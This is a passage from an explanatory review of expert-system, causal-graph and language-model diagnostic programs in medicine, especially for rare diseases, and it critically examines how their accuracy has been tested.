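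*Digital twin-based hybrid framework for steam generator clogging prognostics* (2026) combines physics with data to forecast how fast deposits will block a steam generator. It uses a digital twin, a computer model that is kept up to date with data from the plant. The paper reports that such models are still used less in the nuclear industry than in civil engineering or renewable energy. Clogging is a promising use for them because it develops slowly, which gives engineers time to check each forecast against what they later find.

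When Mahamadou Saley and colleagues published their results, the sampling machine they studied still ran on its experts' if–then rules. One rule stops the cycle if the temperature passes 314°C during heating. These rules raise an alarm only once a fault has occurred. The team next plans to run the learned program alongside the live machine.

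## How well has expert-written knowledge worked in medical diagnosis?

Doctors have built diagnostic programs from written knowledge since the early 1970s, and they have far more cases to test them on than reactor engineers do. On difficult cases from hospital files, these programs have often done about as well as good doctors. There is much less evidence that the programs improve diagnosis in ordinary clinics.

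### From MYCIN to DXplain

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred rules about blood infections and meningitis. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number showing how strongly its findings supported its conclusion. If two rules supported the same bacterium as the cause, one with a factor of 0.6 and the other with 0.4, the program combined them as 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. This overstates the evidence when both rules respond to the same underlying fact.

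In a 1979 test, eight specialists rated treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing which ones the program MYCIN had chosen. They found MYCIN's treatments acceptable in 65 percent of ratings, and those of five Stanford specialists in 42.5 to 62.5 percent, depending on the specialist. MYCIN beat the best of the five by two ratings out of 80. The test measured prescribing more than diagnosis, because a doctor can choose a drug that works against every likely bacterium without knowing which one is present.

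At the University of Pittsburgh, the physician Jack Myers and two colleagues built INTERNIST-1, a program intended to cover all of internal medicine. It had profiles of more than 500 diseases. Each finding in a profile had one score for how strongly it suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have it. In 1982 they reported a test on 19 difficult published cases with 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program found 25 of them, the patients' own doctors found 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases in print found 35. Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records*, cite an estimate that the knowledge base took about fifteen person-years to build. They call such hand-made models brittle and hard to adapt to new diseases or settings.

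Its successor, QMR, ran on a personal computer, and doctors could use it as a reference book as well as for suggestions. QMR was one of two programs tested in a 1999 trial in which students, residents and senior doctors worked through 36 hard cases, first alone and then with a program's help. Their lists of possible diagnoses included the right one in 39.5 percent of cases before they used the program and 45.4 percent after. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) report in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* that medical students gained the most.

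Massachusetts General Hospital, where Feldman and colleagues work, has developed a similar program, DXplain, since the 1980s. DXplain now has more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 clinical findings. A doctor enters a patient's findings and gets a ranked list of diseases. Clicking on a disease shows which findings support it and which others would make it more likely. Earlier studies reported that DXplain improved residents' diagnoses and shortened hospital stays for patients with complex conditions.

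Some of these programs did well in tests, but doctors made little routine use of them. A reactor's instruments can send data directly to a diagnostic program, but a doctor had to type in the patient's findings, and DXplain still accepts only terms from its own vocabulary. The doctor also had to realise that a case needed a second opinion, and doctors are often confident when they are wrong. Feldman and colleagues would like diagnostic programs to work more like drug-interaction software, which reads the patient's record and alerts the doctor without being asked.

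### One small graph for each disease

DUCG, the causal-graph method from reactors, had been applied to medicine by 2014, with a model for vertigo. *AI-aided general clinical diagnoses verified by third-parties with dynamic uncertain causality graph* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) explains how specialists build the medical versions. They start from a chief complaint, the main problem that brings a patient to the doctor, and list the diseases that can cause it, whichever hospital department treats them. They then draw a small graph for each disease, and the software merges the graphs. A finding that several diseases share, such as fever, becomes a single variable with an arrow from each of those diseases.

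The model for joint pain covers 23 diseases, each with its own graph. The graph for Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks, includes a spreading red rash and travel in the countryside. The graph for polymyositis, an inflammation of the muscles, includes weakness near the trunk and the result of a muscle biopsy. A specialist can correct one graph without changing the others. As with reactor faults, the graph for a rare disease takes about as much work to write as the graph for a common one.

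Patients differ from reactors in ways that required additions to the method. *Computer-Aided Diagnoses for Sore Throat Based on Dynamic Uncertain Causality Graph* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows two of them in a model with 27 diseases, 354 variables and 651 arrows. One of the diseases is laryngopharyngeal reflux, in which stomach contents reach the throat.

The first addition is risk factors, which change a disease's prior. For reflux the prior is 0.03, but a history of gullet inflammation multiplies it by 10, to 0.3. The second is decisive findings, which can establish a disease almost by themselves. For reflux, the specialists chose improvement on drugs that reduce stomach acid. That choice seems generous, since many sore throats improve anyway, but specialists can assign such a finding a confidence below 100 percent.

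In the 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues made a third addition, a type of variable that serves only as a heading and drops out of the calculation. It prevents specialists from drawing arrows in the wrong direction. Doctors group test results under headings such as "thyroid function", and a specialist might naturally draw an arrow from a pituitary tumour to abnormal thyroid function, then arrows from there to each low hormone reading. Because the low readings make the thyroid function abnormal, the arrows to the readings would be backwards and their probabilities would be wrong.

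### The same patient with more tests

Bu and colleagues follow a young man with a sore throat, hoarseness and an urge to clear his throat. The table shows the program's probabilities at three stages.

| Disease | Symptoms only | After a look at the larynx | After acid monitoring and blood tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laryngopharyngeal reflux | 25.5% | 82.7% | 99.98% |
| Chronic laryngitis | 39.5% | 6.1% | under 0.1% |
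| Chronic pharyngitis | 26.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Acute laryngitis | 1.9% | 11.1% | under 0.1% |

From symptoms alone, the program ranked the correct disease, reflux, third. The examination then found swollen vocal cords, which reflux and acute laryngitis can explain but the other two candidates cannot. Acute laryngitis left three other symptoms unexplained, so the program, using the same graph, now ranked reflux far ahead.

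A program that depends this much on tests should help the doctor choose them, and Zhang and colleagues give a formula for this in their 2024 paper on DUCG in medicine. For each possible test, the program works out how far each result would move the probability of each disease, then averages these changes, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose a disease has a probability of 20 percent, and a test has a 25 percent chance of raising this to 65 percent and a 75 percent chance of lowering it to 5 percent. The average change is 0.25 × 45 + 0.75 × 15, or 22.5 percentage points. The program gives more weight to dangerous diseases, then adjusts for the cost of the test and any harm to the patient. The paper doesn't include a worked example or a trial of whether following the recommendations leads to better diagnoses.

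### Tests at outside hospitals

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues reported tests of six models that specialists in Beijing had built. One hospital in Suining, in Sichuan province, and a group of six in Chongqing ran the tests, and none of them had helped to build the models. For each disease, the testers picked up to ten good-quality cases at random from the records, typed in the findings and compared the program's answer with the recorded diagnosis.

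| Chief complaint | Diseases in the model at Suining | Correct at Suining | Lowest score for one disease at Suining | Correct in Chongqing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pain | 23 | 132 of 133 | 90% | 132 of 132 |
| Shortness of breath | 28 | 195 of 202 | 80% | 216 of 216 |
| Cough with phlegm | 32 | 219 of 220 | 90% | 223 of 223 |
| Nosebleed | 24 | 134 of 137 | 90% | 131 of 131 |
| Fever with rash | 59 | 384 of 386 | 90% | 94 of 94 |
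| Abdominal pain | 99 | 602 of 612 | 83% | 383 of 383 |

The share of tested cases that the program got right, which the paper calls total precision, ranged from 96.5 to 100 percent. Every disease with test cases scored at least 80 percent.

The limit of ten cases per disease keeps a few common diseases from dominating the score. Of the 6,766 joint-pain records at Suining, 6,483 (95.8 percent) concerned five common diseases: gout, lupus, osteoarthritis, rheumatoid arthritis and injuries. A program that recognised these five and missed the other 18 could score 95.8 percent on the full set, but it would have scored only 38 percent on the 133 cases that the testers used.

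Equal sampling also hides how often the program diagnoses a rare disease in patients who don't have it. If it mistook 1 percent of the patients with the five common diseases for cases of polymyositis, that would be about 65 false diagnoses. Suining had only five real cases, so more than nine in ten of the program's polymyositis diagnoses would be wrong. The test included only 50 patients with the common diseases, so it could easily have missed a 1 percent error rate.

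Six of the 23 diseases had no records at Suining, including Lyme disease, which had none in Chongqing either. The specialists could still write a graph for such a disease, but neither group of hospitals could check it. Chongqing hospitals later tested a larger set of 13 models, in which 77 of 424 diseases had no suitable records.

### What counted as correct

*Development of an artificial intelligence diagnostic model* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) first reported the shortness-of-breath result at Suining, with the same 202 cases, so the two papers are one piece of evidence. It also explains the scoring in more detail. In 158 of the 195 correct cases, the program's first-ranked disease was in the patient's record. In the other 37, the program suggested several diseases, and the testers counted the case as correct if all of them were in the record or if the testers and the model's builder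 agreed with the suggestions. Counting only first-ranked answers lowers the accuracy from 96.5 to 78 percent.

The right figure is probably somewhere in between. A breathless patient may well have two diseases at once, and a hospital record can be incomplete, but a model's builder should not help to judge its answers. The sore-throat test was stricter and counted only the first-ranked disease, and the program still got 194 of 196 cases right. It mistook one case of glandular fever for tonsillitis and one infection around the tonsil for chronic pharyngitis, both times choosing a more common disease.

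The cases were also easier than those a doctor faces at a first visit. The testers used only patients who had left hospital with a confirmed diagnosis, because outpatient diagnoses were too uncertain to test against. Their files usually contain the tests that confirmed the diagnosis. None of the papers describes hiding the diagnosis from the person entering the findings, who may notice findings that support it more readily if they know it.

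The perfect scores in Chongqing also need explaining. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues called such scores reasonable because the developers can trace and correct any mistake in the graph. If the developers corrected some mistakes during the tests and then counted those cases as correct, the scores would show that DUCG is easy to repair, which is useful, but they wouldn't show how well it would diagnose new patients.

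### A million cases and 17 known errors

The 2024 paper covers 46 DUCG models for 54 chief complaints and more than 1,000 diseases. Hundreds of village clinics and smaller hospitals in China have used them since 2020. By the end of 2023, clinicians had used them for 1.06 million real diagnoses, and the developers had identified 17 as wrong. In 12 of these, the model did not include the patient's disease. For example, the abdominal-pain model did not include pelvic inflammation. Four came from wrong causal links and one from a wrong disease code.

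The program's real error rate must be higher than the one in 62,000 implied by 17 errors in 1.06 million cases. At Suining, with full hospital records, the six models were wrong in 24 of 1,690 cases, or 1.4 percent. At that rate, the 1.06 million cases would contain about 15,000 errors. The clinics probably saw a larger share of easy cases, but even a tenth of that rate would give about 1,500 errors.

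The count is so low because it includes only errors that clinicians noticed and reported. A clinician who disagreed with the program could click a button, and the developers then discussed the case with the clinician. In the two areas with published figures, clinicians reported 590 disagreements. About 230 of these turned out to be mistakes in using the program or chronic diseases that needed no diagnosis. In 342 others, the clinician and developers agreed after discussion that the program had been right, and in 14 that it had been wrong. Nobody followed the patients to find out what they actually had.

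In 2022 Zhang and colleagues objected to two rival systems based on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) on the grounds that use in primary care cannot establish precision, because clinics there lack the tests, knowledge and experience to judge a diagnosis. The same objection applies to DUCG. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had completed a prospective study of DUCG, one that follows new patients from their first visit, but argued that feedback from clinicians makes up for this "to some extent".

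Doctors who agree with the sore-throat model may still be missing cases of reflux. Primary-care doctors in Jiaozhou used the model for 7,236 patients and questioned its answer once. They recorded 564 cases of chronic pharyngitis and 29 of reflux, a ratio of about 19 to 1, although the priors in the graph imply about 3 to 1. Reflux may be rarer in those clinics, or it may be going undiagnosed. The young man in the worked example would have been diagnosed with chronic laryngitis if his larynx had not been examined, and many clinics cannot do that examination. The doctors' near-total agreement with the model does not show which explanation is right.

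The developers also report that clinicians' diagnostic ability improved. In 2021 the 223 clinicians in Jiaozhou who used DUCG diagnosed 472 different diseases with it, compared with 244 without it in 2019. One village clinician went from 12 diseases to 88. Clinicians were evidently considering more possibilities, which is valuable if they had been overlooking uncommon diseases. But this measure counts different diagnoses whether or not they are right, so a program that named diseases at random would also raise it.

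### Learning the links from hospital records

Rotmensch and colleagues tried to avoid writing a graph of diseases and symptoms by hand by learning one from the records of 273,174 emergency department visits in Boston. Their software searched doctors' and nurses' notes for the names of 156 diseases and 491 symptoms, ignoring phrases such as "no fever". It then estimated how strongly each disease was linked to each symptom. Doctors rated the suggested links without knowing whether they came from the software or from a graph that Google had compiled with expert help.

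The best version used the noisy-OR rule. At a setting where it found 60 percent of the links that the doctors had accepted, about 85 percent of its links were correct. Two simpler methods, which looked at one disease at a time, made mistakes such as linking shingles with bone loss because both are common in old people. The noisy-OR version partly avoided such mistakes by considering all the diseases together.

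The learned graph included some real but infrequent symptoms that doctors don't easily recall, such as dark urine with gallstones. It also reflected the emergency department, where multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease were far more common than one would expect from Google's graph. An expert graph does not automatically adjust to a new setting.

However, the researchers excluded diseases with fewer than 100 mentions and symptoms with fewer than 10, which removed 34 percent of the symptoms in Google's graph. One was the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease, which staff had spelled in so many ways that the software counted fewer than ten mentions. The Beijing specialists had included this rash in their Lyme graph without using any records.

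The study tested the links but did not use them to diagnose patients, so it can't show whether a learned graph would diagnose better than an expert-written one. Rotmensch and colleagues suggest having software propose links and a clinician reject the bad ones, which are fewer than two in ten. This should save much of the fifteen person-years that INTERNIST-1 needed. But a clinician who only rejects links will not add missing ones, such as the rash, so somebody still has to look for them.

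### DXplain against language models

Feldman and colleagues compared DXplain with two language models from early 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5. They used the 36 hard cases from the 1999 trial. The cases were unpublished, so the language models were unlikely to have been trained on them. Each system listed 25 possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. The language models were given each case as written. For DXplain, six doctors marked the findings in each case and two members of the DXplain team translated them into the program's vocabulary, all without knowing the diagnosis.

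| System | Right diagnosis in its 25, without laboratory results | Right diagnosis in its 25, with laboratory results | Right diagnosis in its top five, with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 20 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 15 of 36 | 23 of 36 | 13 of 36 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 of 36 | 21 of 36 | 8 of 36 |

DXplain led in every column, but with only 36 cases none of the differences was statistically significant. Skilled people also prepared DXplain's input, help that a busy doctor would not have. All 36 diseases were already in its knowledge base, so the test did not cover diseases that the model lacks, which caused most of the confirmed DUCG errors.

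The program's misses had familiar causes. One disease profile lacked a relevant blood protein, which amounts to a missing arrow. Another counted weeks of pain too heavily against a tear in the aorta, and the patient had had chest pain for three weeks. In several cases the findings were vague and the disease rare, so the program ranked common diseases first. This is usually right, but it is a drawback in a program that doctors consult mainly when they suspect something unusual.

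DXplain missed nine of the 36 diagnoses in every version of the test. Six of those nine were listed by at least one of the two language models, so the three systems together covered 33. Some of that gain comes from having up to 75 suggestions instead of 25. Developers could also use disagreements between the systems to find profiles that need correcting.

### What newer models change

DXplain's small lead over models from early 2024 is little evidence of how it compares with current ones. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2026, has one language model play five doctors with different jobs, such as choosing tests, watching costs and arguing against the favoured diagnosis. According to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, it diagnosed about 83 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 36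 percent for doctors who were allowed to look things up. The system had to ask for information and order tests as it went along, which is closer to a doctor's work than reading a finished case.

One patient had weak legs, repeated falls, easy bruising and bleeding gums. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, focused on the nerves and did not find the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier stomach operation and a diet low in fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy. The arguing doctor looks for findings that the favoured diagnosis leaves unexplained, and DUCG accounts for such findings by lowering the disease's probability. But DUCG can diagnose scurvy only if specialists have already put it into the right model, while a language model can draw on almost anything in the medical literature. This wider coverage is a large advantage, since missing diseases caused most of DUCG's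 confirmed errors.

These results are limited because the doctors in the comparison were generalists working under simulated conditions (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026), and the cases came from a journal that chooses puzzles for specialists. The published cases may also have been in the models' training data, while Feldman and colleagues' cases almost certainly were not. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found that a specialised program was still better than language models at ranking rare genetic diseases.

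Results with ordinary patients are more modest. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, a 2026 study, gave three language models the structured records and chest X-rays of 120 patients as they came through a lung clinic. ChatGPT-5.2 agreed with the reference diagnosis in 65 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent for the doctors' primary diagnosis. DUCG could be tested the same way, and so many clinics use it that its developers could recruit 120 patients within days.

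Language models could also make the older programs easier to use. Feldman and colleagues have preliminary evidence that a language model can reliably pick the findings out of a doctor's notes and translate them into DXplain's vocabulary. This would remove the typing that discouraged doctors for forty years, while DXplain would still produce a ranking that a doctor can trace back to written links. Wrong translations would be a new source of error, so the doctor would need to see the extracted findings to catch them.

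## How are rare diseases diagnosed when there are few patients to learn from?

Doctors diagnose many rare diseases by comparing the patient with written descriptions of each disease, which specialists can compile from a handful of published cases. Software has helped with this comparison for decades. Language models can now do it too, and some of the most accurate ones use the same public databases as the older software.

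### How many diseases and how few patients

Researchers have identified over 10,000 rare diseases, which together affect between 3.5 and 8 percent of people, according to *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*. The European catalogue Orphanet lists more than 7,000, so the count depends on how diseases are distinguished. A disease that affects one person in a million has about 60 patients in a country of 60 million. Records are scarce even worldwide. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained a language model called RaDaR partly on 49,170 published cases, which covered only 3.5 percent of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million.

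Diagnosis took an average of 4.7 years in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, a survey of 6,507 people with 1,675 rare diseases in 41 European countries. The average was 3.4 years in *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region*, a 2025 study of 7,909 patients in southern Italy. Times varied widely, and 44 percent of the people in the European survey had a diagnosis within six months of first seeing a health professional. Neither average includes people who still have no diagnosis.

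### Matching a patient with written descriptions

A program called Phenomizer, released in 2009, ranks diseases by how closely their descriptions resemble the patient. Robinson, in *Bioontologies*, a lecture by one of its developers, explains the method:

1. The doctor codes the patient's features in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of signs, symptoms and test findings. "Large head" and "macrocephaly" share one code, with a definition based on head measurements. The codes form a hierarchy, in which a cataract is a kind of lens abnormality.
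2. Specialists have already described each disease with the same codes.
3. The program gives each code a weight, −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the share of diseases that have that feature or a more specific version of it. A feature of every disease weighs 0, and a feature of one disease in 256 weighs 8.
4. For each of the patient's features, the program finds the closest feature in the disease's description. The score for the pair is the weight of the most specific category that contains both.
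5. The program averages these scores for each disease.

Suppose a patient has seizures and a dislocated lens in one eye. In an invented catalogue of 256 diseases, seizures occur in 64 and have a weight of 2, while a dislocated lens occurs in only two and has a weight of 7. Sixteen of the diseases cause some abnormality of the lens, so that broader category has a weight of 4. Disease A causes seizures and cataracts, and disease B causes a dislocated lens and unusual height.

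| Patient's feature | Closest feature of disease A | Score | Closest feature of disease B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures | Seizures | 2 | None | 0 |
| Dislocated lens | Cataract, another lens abnormality | 4 | Dislocated lens | 7 |
| **Average** | | **3** | | **3.5** |

Disease B ranks first because it explains the more unusual feature exactly. A simple count of matches would have favoured A, which matches one feature exactly and the other closely. But the ranking depends on how precisely the doctor records the features. If the doctor records only "abnormal lens", both diseases score 4 for it, and A ranks first by 3 to 2.

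A disease with a long list of features will resemble almost any patient in some way. *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases*, a review of such programs, explains that Phenomizer therefore converts each disease's similarity score into a *p* value, the probability of a score at least that high arising by chance, and ranks the diseases by it. The score still ignores how common each disease is and which features the patient lacks. Another program, Phenotips, accounts for both.

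This method handles a disease with five known patients the same way as one with five thousand, as long as someone has described it. That makes it a good fit for what engineers call unseen faults. But when the RaDaR team tried to cover rare diseases, they found that nearly 2,000 had no description the method could use.

### Adding the patient's DNA

The program Exomiser uses the same codes but can also analyse the patient's genetic variants. Everyone carries many variants, most of them harmless. Exomiser looks for those that are rare and likely to damage a gene, and ranks genes higher if their known diseases have features similar to the patient's.

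Genetic data help a great deal. Exomiser ranked the right gene first for 82.6 percent of 4,877 patients from the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing programme. Given only coded features, it ranked the right disease first in 35.5 percent of 5,213 published cases. The two figures concern different patients and tasks, but DNA probably accounts for much of the gap. All 4,877 patients already had a molecular diagnosis, so the higher figure leaves out people whose disease gene nobody has found. DNA also can't help much with rare infections or other diseases that are not inherited.

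The UK's National Health Service uses Exomiser in its genetic testing. *The Monarch Initiative in 2024*, from the group that develops Exomiser, stresses that the program needs regular updates with newly discovered links between genes and diseases. The expert systems of the 1980s had the same maintenance problem, but each plant had to solve it alone, whereas genetic laboratories share one set of public databases.

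### Why language models fit neither camp

A language model is a data-driven method, but its training data include written knowledge such as textbooks and case reports. It may therefore learn about a disease from one published description, without any patient records. But a doctor can't look up the link between a disease and a symptom inside the model, correct it, or get a list of the diseases the model doesn't cover, as someone who writes rules or a causal graph can.

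A model also learns less about diseases that few people write about. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without access to outside sources. It ranked the right disease first in 35.1 percent of one public set of 370 cases, but in only 10.7 percent of another 150 cases, whose diseases the researchers could not link to Orphanet, a rare-disease database. Those diseases stood in for newly described or poorly indexed ones.

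*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports that ordinary training of models on solved cases improved results on similar cases but often worsened them on unfamiliar groups of patients, including one group with rare diseases. This was probably because the models had memorised particular pairs of diseases and symptoms.

Exomiser has already lost part of its lead over language models. On the 5,213 cases, the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, ranked the right disease first in 23.6 percent, 12 points behind Exomiser. Several members of the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser, ran that comparison. In 2026 the RaDaR team tested their model on the same cases and found the right disease among its first five suggestions in 48 percent, more often than any of the older programs they tried. But in the earlier comparison, which used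 different scoring rules, Exomiser had the right disease among its first three suggestions in 46 percent. The rules for counting an answer as correct can therefore matter as much as the choice of program.

### DeepRare

DeepRare combines language models with written sources, so it is a hybrid in the terms used for reactors. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and affiliated institutions described it in *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (*Nature*, February 2026). A doctor can enter free text, HPO codes or a file of genetic variants. A central program coordinates several language-model agents and more than 40 specialised tools, and returns a ranked list of diseases with references for its reasoning.

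The tests covered 6,401 cases and 2,919 diseases, or about two cases per disease. With clinical features alone, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 57.18 percent of cases. With genetic data it did so in about 69 percent, compared with about 56 percent for Exomiser. Exomiser's score is far below the 82.6 percent it reached in the British patients, which is a good reason not to compare scores from different sets of cases.

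DeepRare also beat experienced specialists at identifying diseases from lists of symptoms, according to RARE Daily's *AI System Has Potential to Shorten Rare Disease Diagnostic Odyssey* (2026). Working from a list suits a program better than a doctor, who would normally examine the patient and ask more questions.

Part of DeepRare's success comes from searching 67,795 solved cases for ones that resemble the new patient. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues report from the published results that, on the public set of 370 cases, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 39.5 percent without this search and in 51.6 to 56.0 percent with it. The search should help least with the rarest diseases, because they have the fewest solved cases. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that DeepRare covers 3,134 diseases, less than a third of those known.

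References let a doctor check the reasoning, but language models sometimes invent them. Ten rare-disease specialists reviewed DeepRare's references in 180 randomly chosen cases, three per case. They judged whether each reference was reliable and relevant to the diagnosis, and the average score was 95.4 percent. If each reference has a 4.6 percent chance of being unreliable or irrelevant, independently of the others, a report with ten references has a 38 percent chance of containing at least one such reference. A sound reference can also support a wrong diagnosis, so the doctor still has to check whether the disease fits the patient.

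### What coding leaves out

The RaDaR team has since tried DeepRare on patients from three Chinese hospitals. The table shows how often each program listed the right disease among its first five suggestions. RaDaR appears twice because the researchers also tested it with only the coded features.

| Hospital | RaDaR, full records | RaDaR, coded features only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 67% | 35% | 32% |
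| Xuanwu | 73% | 29% | 37% |
| Xijing | 84% | 56% | 63% |

RaDaR's lead disappears when it has only coded features, and DeepRare then does slightly better at two of the three hospitals. Most of that lead therefore seems to come from information the codes leave out. The researchers found that software had sometimes extracted the wrong features from the records, and that coding had lost details important for the diagnosis. This is the abnormal-lens problem on a larger scale. DeepRare also accepts free text, so its developers might have got better results from it.

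These tests used the hospital admission records of patients with a confirmed rare disease. If a record named the disease, the researchers cut it off just before the first mention to avoid revealing the diagnosis. The remaining text may still describe medical tests that a doctor ordered because they already suspected the disease.

### A written procedure for a language model

liteOdyssey, the system that Nguyen, Gray and colleagues developed, also gives a language model access to public databases, but adds a written procedure for using them. The procedure has no list of which symptoms go with which disease. It tells the model to start from the most specific features, look for candidate genes, and set out the case for and against each disease. If a group of features remains unexplained, the model has to search again, and before it finishes it must compare its leading diagnosis with rarer diseases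 that might fit better.

The researchers began with a procedure from expert practice and revised it on 50 cases. In each round, GPT-5.4 followed the procedure, and a second language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, looked for errors in the reasoning and proposed a change. A clinician accepted a change only if it was medically sound and did not worsen the results on the other cases. After 42 rounds, 17 of which led to changes, the researchers froze the procedure.

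The researchers then tested GPT-5.4 with increasing amounts of help. The table shows how often it ranked the right disease first, counting only exact matches to the disease code.

| What GPT-5.4 had | Public set of 370 cases | 150 cases not linked to Orphanet |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's features | 34.3% | 6.0% |
| Better instructions as well | 36.8% | 4.7% |
| Public databases as well | 44.9% | 30.7% |
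| The full written procedure | 55.9% | 60.7% |

Better instructions alone made little difference overall, and no meaningful difference for thinly documented diseases. Access to databases helped much more, and the procedure added a further gain. On the 679 diseases that did not appear among the 50 development cases, the system was right 59.0 percent of the time, against 25.9 percent for the model alone. This ability to handle diseases not used in development is valuable because most diseases in this field have hardly any patients.

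The 60.7 percent for thinly documented diseases may be too high, however. Those cases come from the PhenoPacket Store, a public collection of cases from published articles, and liteOdyssey can search PubMed, the main index of medical articles. If only a few articles describe a disease, the search could find the one that reported the test patient. The public databases may also draw on that article. GPT-5.4 scored only 6 percent without tools, so it had probably not simply memorised the cases, and any leak would have come through the search. A doctor would search the literature too, but would not find a new patient's own case there.

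The test on private records supports the same conclusion. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme, takes patients whom ordinary investigation has failed to diagnose. The researchers adapted the procedure with 50 of its cases and ran it with GPT-5.3 on 515 patients whom the network had eventually diagnosed. The procedure ranked the right disease first in 20.4 percent of cases, against 16.7 percent for the model alone. Doctors who did not know which system had produced each answer also preferred liteOdyssey's, and found the exact diagnosis in 31.8 percent of its answers against 26.6 percent of those from the model alone. The improvement is real but much smaller than the gain on published cases. Part of the difference is probably because these patients are harder to diagnose, and leaks may explain some of the rest.

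### Simulated patients as training data

Because real cases are scarce, RaDaR was also trained on simulated ones, an approach similar to that of reactor engineers. Language models turned sets of features from Orphanet and the HPO into realistic case histories. This produced 104,666 simulated patients, about twice the number of real ones, and raised the share of the very rarest diseases with training cases from 3.5 to 33 percent.

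The team trained smaller versions of the model to measure what the simulated patients contributed. A version trained only on real cases reached 37.6 percent accuracy, and one trained only on simulated cases reached 39.1 percent. Adding simulated cases to the real ones raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points for diseases that had no real cases in the training data.

Adding simulated patients improved accuracy, but with sharply diminishing returns. Accuracy grew roughly as the number of simulated patients per disease to the power 0.082, so going from one patient per disease to thirty multiplied accuracy by only about 1.3.

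A simulated patient can have only the features that someone has written down. If a disease's description lacks a symptom, simulated patients with that disease will tend to lack it too, and the model will learn that the symptom counts against the disease. Reactor operators learned a wrong pattern from the Babcock & Wilcox simulator in the same way. In medicine, tests on real patients can expose such mistakes. RaDaR's results at outside hospitals are some evidence that its simulated patients were realistic enough to be useful.

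### Do these programs help doctors?

The RaDaR team also ran a randomized trial with doctors in neurology, internal medicine and paediatrics, in which 84 enrolled and 76 finished. Each doctor diagnosed five cases, using either an internet search alone or an internet search and RaDaR. Doctors with RaDaR were right in 49 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for those without it, and both groups took just under four minutes per case. Before getting any help, the groups had been right in 13 and 12 percent of cases, respectively.

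This is stronger evidence than a program's own score, because the doctors had to decide when to trust it. They did not always decide well, and those using RaDaR were highly confident in 66 percent of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27 percent for doctors using only the internet. A confident wrong diagnosis can be worse than an uncertain one, since the doctor may stop looking. Because the trial concerned rare diseases, it can't show how often RaDaR would lead doctors to suspect a rare disease in someone with a common one.

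Another of the team's studies examined how much time the program might have saved. They gave RaDaR the records of 113 patients visit by visit and compared when it listed the right disease with when a doctor first recorded suspecting it. RaDaR listed the disease among up to ten suggestions before that visit in 61 percent of cases, and was ahead by 1.9 months on average. These patients had waited an average of 46 months from their first symptoms, 40 of those months before they reached the specialist hospital, so a program used only there could not have saved most of that time. Using it earlier might save more, but earlier records contain less information and come from many more people without a rare disease.

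In a study covered by ABC News in *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026), an AI model helped diagnose some people whose illnesses had gone unexplained for years.

### Screening everyone at the first visit

*RareAlert* addresses the earlier stage. It estimates the risk that a patient has any rare disease, without identifying which one, using only the patient's age, sex, history and physical examination. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a separate team from RaDaR's and based mainly at Sichuan University, want doctors to use it for every patient at a first visit.

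To build RareAlert, researchers had ten language models score the risk of rare disease in each case and explain their reasoning. A second program learned to combine the ten scores, and the researchers then trained one small model to reproduce the result, so that a clinic could run it on its own computers. If one patient has a rare disease and another does not, RareAlert gives the first a higher score 91.7 percent of the time. Averaging the ten models' scores ranks the two patients correctly 90.9 percent of the time, so the extra training mainly makes the system smaller and cheaper to run.

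At the chosen threshold, RareAlert caught 77.8 percent of the rare cases and wrongly flagged 6.5 percent of the others. A reported 81.8 percent of its alerts were correct, but about 24 percent of the patients in the data had a rare disease, far more than at an ordinary clinic. If one in 100 new patients had an undiagnosed rare disease, then among 10,000 patients the program would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag about 644, so only 11 percent of its alerts would be correct. That could still be worthwhile if the next step were a question or a cheap blood test, but not if every alert led to a specialist referral.

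The ordinary cases also came from different sources than many of the rare ones. The team collected published case reports by searching for rare diseases, and added records from an American hospital database. If most of the rare cases were published reports and most of the others were hospital notes, the program may partly have learned to tell the two kinds of writing apart. None of the data came from actual first visits to a general practice. The team acknowledge that RareAlert needs testing on new patients, and *RareLens* (2026) has since made it part of a wider system that also suggests diagnoses and treatments.

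## How can a diagnostic system be tested when its faults have hardly ever occurred?

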